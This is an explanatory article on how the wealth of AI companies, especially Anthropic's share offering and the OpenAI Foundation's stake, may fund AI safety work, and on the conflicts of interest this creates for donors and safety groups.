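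The rule also doesn't fully separate Coefficient from the shares. Coefficient has supported AMF for 15 years, and in August 2026 it provided $212 million of a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Coefficient Giving (2026). If AMF one day made $212 million from the shares, Coefficient could cut its own giving to AMF by that amount and spend the money on something else, leaving it about as well off as if it had kept the shares. The profits are probably too distant and uncertain to sway anyone choosing policy grants today. Coefficient could remove this indirect financial interest by promising not to reduce its other gifts to AMF when the shares pay out.

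## Anthropic and OpenAI: donations made from AI company shares

Coefficient Giving gives its shares in safety start-ups to a malaria charity so that it won't profit from the AI policies it funds. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, were founded on the idea that people worried about advanced AI should build it themselves and study its dangers as they went. OpenAI tried to fund this work with donations but abandoned that approach within four years, while Anthropic relied on investors from the start. Charities now own some of the shares in these two companies, and the owners of many other shares have promised to give them away.

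### OpenAI outgrows its donors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity. Its backers, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Reid Hoffman, announced pledges of $1 billion, but donors eventually gave about $130 million. Less than $45 million of that came from Musk.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years from 2017, more than a fifth of the total. It mainly wanted influence, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

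Training large models soon cost far more than donors were offering. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the charity's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any return beyond that would go to the charity. Four months later Microsoft invested $1 billion, nearly eight times what donors gave in total.

The charity's board could still dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Karnofsky had given up his board seat in 2021. Helen Toner, who voted to dismiss Altman, had once worked at Open Philanthropy, but a board seat gave directors little power when the staff and Microsoft could carry on the business without the charity.

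In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the caps and became a public benefit corporation. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, with a right to more if the company's value rises far enough. By the end of the year the foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and the right to more was worth another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

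OpenAI's charity received $130 million in donations and now has $167 billion on paper. This is the best argument for Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, although investors' money created nearly all of that value. The argument against the grant is that it helped launch a company that sped up the technology its safety-minded donors feared. Open Philanthropy could hardly have prevented this by keeping its money, but its name and board seat also made OpenAI look safer than it might have otherwise.

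### Anthropic starts with investors

Seven OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic in 2021. They left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, though some former employees also told Nolan about personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026).

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, about as much as OpenAI had ever received in donations. Dustin Moskovitz and the Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic also took part. FTX led the next round. A donor who wanted safety research at the frontier had a clear reason to invest, because the money would pay for the research and, if the company did well, the shares would pay for much more.

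The investment rose in value far more than these investors probably expected. It also gave several of the main funders of AI safety a stake in one of the companies that safety groups are supposed to watch.

Anthropic tried to protect its purpose through its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

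### What the companies' own money buys

Both companies now employ many safety researchers. Anthropic's staff study what happens inside its models, test them for deception and look for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI's staff do similar work on alignment and on monitoring the AI agents the company uses internally. These researchers have things no foundation can give them, including unreleased models, vast computing power and colleagues who can put a finding into a product within weeks.

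A company's spending on safety research is hard to separate from its other research spending. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as a public benefit. That is sensible, but by the same reasoning, work with a large public benefit and no commercial value does not naturally belong in the company. Examples include a study of a competitor's safeguards and research into how governments could enforce a halt to AI development.

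A company can also change its mind about its own budget. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. By May 2024 both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had broken it up. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised computing power. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and moved to Anthropic. A charity with a signed grant agreement could have used it to support a legal claim.

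A company cannot get an independent opinion by spending more on its own staff either. OpenAI has started to bring in outside assessors, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four. The rules cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and how long assessors must wait before publishing. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire in the summer, which makes Goodfire an awkward choice of assessor.

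### Anthropic's shares go on sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. It sold 980 million shares for a record $81.3 billion, at a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) distinguishes three ways some of this wealth may reach charities. The three differ a lot in how firm the promises are and who will choose the recipients.

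#### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic itself has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a baseline, reportedly $83 a share. With that baseline, the first addition could come at $124.50 a share, when the original shares would be worth about $105 billion and the extra 2% about $42 billion. With the addition, the fund would have grown from $70 billion to about $148 billion.

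The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Anthropic said it chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. It ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. Its main example of a use for the money was helping workers AI might displace.

Anthropic announced the fund without disclosing who would oversee it or receive the money (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). It has since promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, but has set no date for the first payments. AI safety organisations have little reason to count on money from the fund, because safety research is staying inside the company and workers are the leading example of who might benefit outside it.

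#### The employees' pledges

About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each one pledged by newer employees. A longer-serving employee who pledges 10,000 shares, worth $830,000 at the flotation price, therefore directs 40,000 shares, worth $3.32 million, to charity.

TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with another $53 billion. The average match is therefore 2.3 to 1, so about 65% of the pledged shares must come from people on the higher matching rate. The company has about 5,300 employees, and pledges average nearly $9 million per participant, though a small number of early employees probably account for most of the money.

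Employee share donations are the most promising source of funding for AI safety because thousands of individuals will choose the recipients, and many of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. The shares Anthropic gives to match them carry no voting rights, so a charity that keeps those shares gets no say in how the company is run.

The match has a cost for other shareholders. Weinberg's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense for its donations. Investors who bought the stock after the disclosure have little reason to complain, but they could press the company to offer future employees a less generous match.

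#### The founders' pledge

The seven founders have each promised to give away 80% of their shares. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, so the promise covers about 1.35 billion, worth $112 billion at the flotation price. This promise is far less firm than the other two. The company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, dates or recipients.

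The founders can give their shares away without losing control of the company. Sataua (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder keeps a say in the special voting share by holding on to just 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the flotation. This removes a common reason for founders to delay giving. It also means that people who have given nearly everything away could still control 50.1% of the votes.

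### How much, and when

All these promises are in shares, so their value changes every trading day. Canelakes recalculated TechCrunch's estimate at several share prices. The table shows the same calculation for each channel and adds a lower price.

| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Employees' pledges and match | Total of the two | Founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55 (company worth about $1tn) | $47bn | $44bn | $91bn | $74bn |
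| $83 (flotation) | $70bn | $66bn | $136bn | $112bn |
| $87.64 (23 November) | $74bn | $70bn | $144bn | $118bn |
| $95 (early on the first day) | $80bn | $76bn | $156bn | $128bn |

Each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.6 billion to the value of the first two channels. The price fell by $8.26 on the second day of trading, which reduced their value by nearly $14 billion. All the funders on Manifund's list together expect to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, so that one-day fall equals more than seven years of giving at that rate. The lowest price in the table is plausible, since Nolan reported on 28 November that Anthropic's market value had slipped closer to $1 trillion.

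Together, the three channels cover about 18% of the company's shares, close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 20% for its commitments to public benefit.

Most of the money is in shares that cannot be sold yet. Companies that list their shares usually have a lock-up, a period in which insiders agree not to sell. For most of Anthropic's shareholders, it lasts up to 180 days, until the middle of May 2027, but could end after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders' lock-up lasts up to a year, until November 2027, or until after the third-quarter results, though they can sell some shares after about 180 days.

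Even then, many employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay out a minimum each year. An organisation that hires staff this winter in the hope of donations from Anthropic employees may not receive the first payment until late 2027 or later, and nobody can predict what the shares will be worth by then.

The company has also pledged ordinary gifts of $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help them use AI. None of these is mainly for AI safety. Its most closely related gift is $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. Canelakes classes that as policy spending rather than charity.

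### What the OpenAI Foundation has promised and paid

The OpenAI Foundation has one board and one pool of assets. It has committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, but gave no timetable when it made the promise, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. If it split the money equally between the two subjects and spent it evenly over ten years, resilience would get $1.25 billion a year, more than Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. Over 40 years, resilience would get about $310 million a year.

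The OpenAI Foundation's actual giving started very slowly. In 2025 it gave about $41 million, nearly all of it to 208 community groups across the United States. That was about 25 cents for every $1,000 of its assets. Private foundations must distribute 5% of their assets each year, which for the Foundation would have been more than $8 billion. But it has filed its tax returns as a public charity, and public charities have no such minimum.

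The OpenAI Foundation's giving has sped up in 2026. The Foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion over a year in health, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. By early December it had approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a New York Times story cited by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

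Little of this is clearly for AI safety. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out the resilience programme in June, and the Foundation announced more than $130 million in first grants. According to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), the grants cover defences against biological threats, defences against cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. If the money were split equally among these four areas, about $33 million would go to model safety. Manifund had no published list of the grants, so its estimate of $250 million for 2026 is based on little evidence.

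Defences against AI-assisted viruses or hackers reduce the harm that a dangerous model can do, so it is reasonable to count them as safety work. They are also the kind of safety work that would make OpenAI least uncomfortable. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and its assets are mostly OpenAI shares, so it is unlikely to fund research into whether OpenAI should stop training larger models.

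The OpenAI Foundation's newest director, Paul Christiano, who joined its board in September 2026, may help. He left OpenAI in 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Few people know more about alignment research or are better able to judge its quality. But he cannot decide on his own what the Foundation funds, and his career is another example of how few people hold the important posts across AI companies, safety organisations and funders.

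### Could AI wealth add $37 billion a year?

Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the wealth created by the leading American AI companies could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropy. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so this would be an increase of 6% to 16%.

The shares that people and institutions have since set aside for charity allow a rough check. The table uses Anthropic's price on 23 November and the OpenAI Foundation's value at the end of 2025. It assumes that each pool pays out 5% a year, as a private foundation would.

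| Pool | Value | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund, employees' pledges and match | $144bn | $7bn |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $118bn | $6bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167bn | $8bn |
| Total | $429bn | $21bn |

At that rate, the pools would produce a little over half of Ransohoff's lower figure of $37 billion a year. Reaching that figure would take 8.6% of the pools a year, which would use up the shares in less than 12 years if they didn't grow in value. Reaching $100 billion a year would take 23% and use them up in a little over four years. Without the founders' pledge, which they can revoke, the total falls to $311 billion, and $37 billion would be 12% of it.

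The lower figure is therefore plausible if donors spend much faster than an ordinary foundation. The upper figure would require either very rapid spending or much more wealth than these pools contain. The table leaves out the wealth of OpenAI's employees, Anthropic's early investors and everyone who made money from other AI companies. How much of this wealth its owners intend to give away is unknown.

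Ransohoff estimated how much donors intend to give, and some experts doubt that they will give that much. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, said that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard." The OpenAI Foundation's first year supports his point, since it had the assets, a mission and a willing board but gave away almost nothing relative to its size.

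Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, sees some reason to expect AI donors to behave differently, because many of them believe the technology brings both extreme danger and great promise. But he noted how few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash expects AI employees to give sooner than earlier generations did, and says they are already giving. Nash runs Daffy, which sells donor-advised funds to people like them, so he may count a contribution to one of its accounts as a gift long before a working charity receives any of the money.

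#### The share for AI safety

Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, and the estimates of the windfall are almost no help in predicting the share. If the total were $37 billion a year, 1% would be $370 million. 5% would be $1.85 billion, about as much as Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026, and 10% would be $3.7 billion, twice the field's present funding.

The few clues about which causes the money will support are mixed. Dario Amodei set out the founders' pledge in a January essay, as part of the response to his worry that concentrated wealth would "break society". The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings have influenced many of these donors, sees a unique opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. The US Treasury Secretary says at least one Anthropic founder will soon give to a government savings scheme for children. In July, Coefficient raised its commitment to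 GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, to $1 billion.

Many of Anthropic's early employees joined because they feared what AI might do, and the company matches their donations at the highest rate. But they may also think that Anthropic already does the most useful safety research, in which case they could reasonably fund malaria nets instead of other AI safety organisations.

### Who gains when the shares rise?

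Donations from AI company shares give safety groups a financial interest in the companies' success. If a group helped to pass a law that slowed the training of new models, and Anthropic's share price fell by a fifth, the fund and the employees' pledges would lose about $29 billion, based on the 23 November price. The law might still be worthwhile, but the group would have made its likely donors much poorer. That could influence which laws the group supports, even if no one there is corrupt.

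#### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake

This conflict first arose with Coefficient's main funders. Moskovitz bought Anthropic shares in 2021, and for several years Open Philanthropy recommended grants for AI policy and AI model testing that could affect a company its main donor partly owned. Open Philanthropy also had family ties to Anthropic through Karnofsky, who married Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025 after leaving Open Philanthropy.

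That same year Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. They haven't disclosed which nonprofit. The transfer addresses the suspicion that they fund AI policy to make themselves richer. It does less to remove the financial interest of the causes they support, because a higher share price may still mean more money for grants.

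Coefficient's rule for its newer investments is stricter, and the public knows which charity owns those shares. But outsiders can't tell who votes the Anthropic shares, when the nonprofit might sell them or whether the proceeds will pay for AI safety work. Naming the nonprofit and publishing a plan for selling the shares would answer most of these questions with little effort.

#### Do safety groups serve Anthropic?

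Some critics think the money explains what safety groups campaign for. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means getting the authorities to make rules that suit a company. Others have extended the charge to the safety groups, arguing that they use money from Anthropic's investors to spread alarm and that the resulting rules would hold back Anthropic's competitors.

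The charge makes some economic sense. A testing requirement that costs every developer $200 million a year is a small expense for a company worth more than $1 trillion but could put a new rival out of business. Anthropic's gift to Public First Action also shows that it is willing to pay for campaigns on AI rules. The charge is much less convincing when a group wants rules that would hurt Anthropic itself. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended money for one such group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2025, although the fund's main donor, Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

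On the day of the flotation, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded the standards group Guidelight, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Adler said many researchers thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic replied that it was trying to start a race to the top by showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

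Protests against Anthropic suggest that the AI safety movement does not work for the company. But protesters and former employees may have little to lose by speaking out, so their freedom to do so is weak evidence that people who run grant-funded organisations are as free.

#### Are they afraid to criticise it?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has claimed that some groups feared losing their funding if they criticised Anthropic. Even without orders from Anthropic, the head of a small organisation might delay a critical report if they knew that their largest donor had friends at the company and money invested in it.

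Hendrycks knows many of these groups and raises money from some of the same donors, so the claim deserves attention. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, Musk's AI company, which competes with Anthropic. The fear is hard to investigate because people who have kept quiet to protect a grant won't want to say so publicly, and outsiders can't tell them apart from people who are quiet because they think Anthropic is doing well.

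Scott Alexander and others have argued against this picture of the field, and several facts support them. METR and Redwood, two of the best-known safety groups, have both published weaknesses in AI companies' safeguards. Redwood did so while Coefficient was its main funder, and Coefficient's staff recommended a larger grant for it in 2026. Tallinn has funded groups that want Anthropic to stop its main work. None of the critics has identified a group that lost a grant because it criticised Anthropic.

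The lack of known punishments is weaker evidence than it looks. Coefficient approaches most of its grantees itself and rarely has to explain why it left someone out, so a group it avoided for being too hostile might never find out. There may also be no known punishments because everyone in the field is careful about what they say. The evidence does make a policy of punishing critics unlikely, but it doesn't show how many people hold back because they expect to be punished.

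Funders could reduce the fear without first proving how common it is. A multi-year grant for general support lets a group publish something unwelcome without facing a renewal the next month. A donor with a stake in Anthropic could let people with no stake or friends there decide on grants for work on the company. Few experienced grantmakers in AI safety meet this condition, but foundations outside the field employ many who do.

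#### Refusing the money

Some organisations avoid the problem by refusing the money. Astralis turns down gifts from major AI companies and their employees, and METR turns down gifts from the staff of frontier AI companies. A funder with such a policy can offer its grantees some protection, since they can criticise any of the companies without annoying their funder's donors. Astralis has still given tens of millions of dollars despite its policy.

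However, a rule against accepting employees' gifts may become expensive, because Anthropic's employees alone direct about $70 billion, including the match. The rule excludes both a software engineer who wants to fund the company's critics and an executive who wants to quieten them. It also doesn't cover investors who made their money from the same shares.

Safety groups will find it harder to decide which donors are too closely tied to AI companies now that anyone can buy Anthropic's shares. A pension fund or foundation that invests in the whole American stock market will soon own some, and so will many people who give a few hundred dollars a year. A safety group could still refuse donors whose wealth comes mainly from AI companies, but it would have to ask donors where their money came from and decide how much from AI companies is too much.
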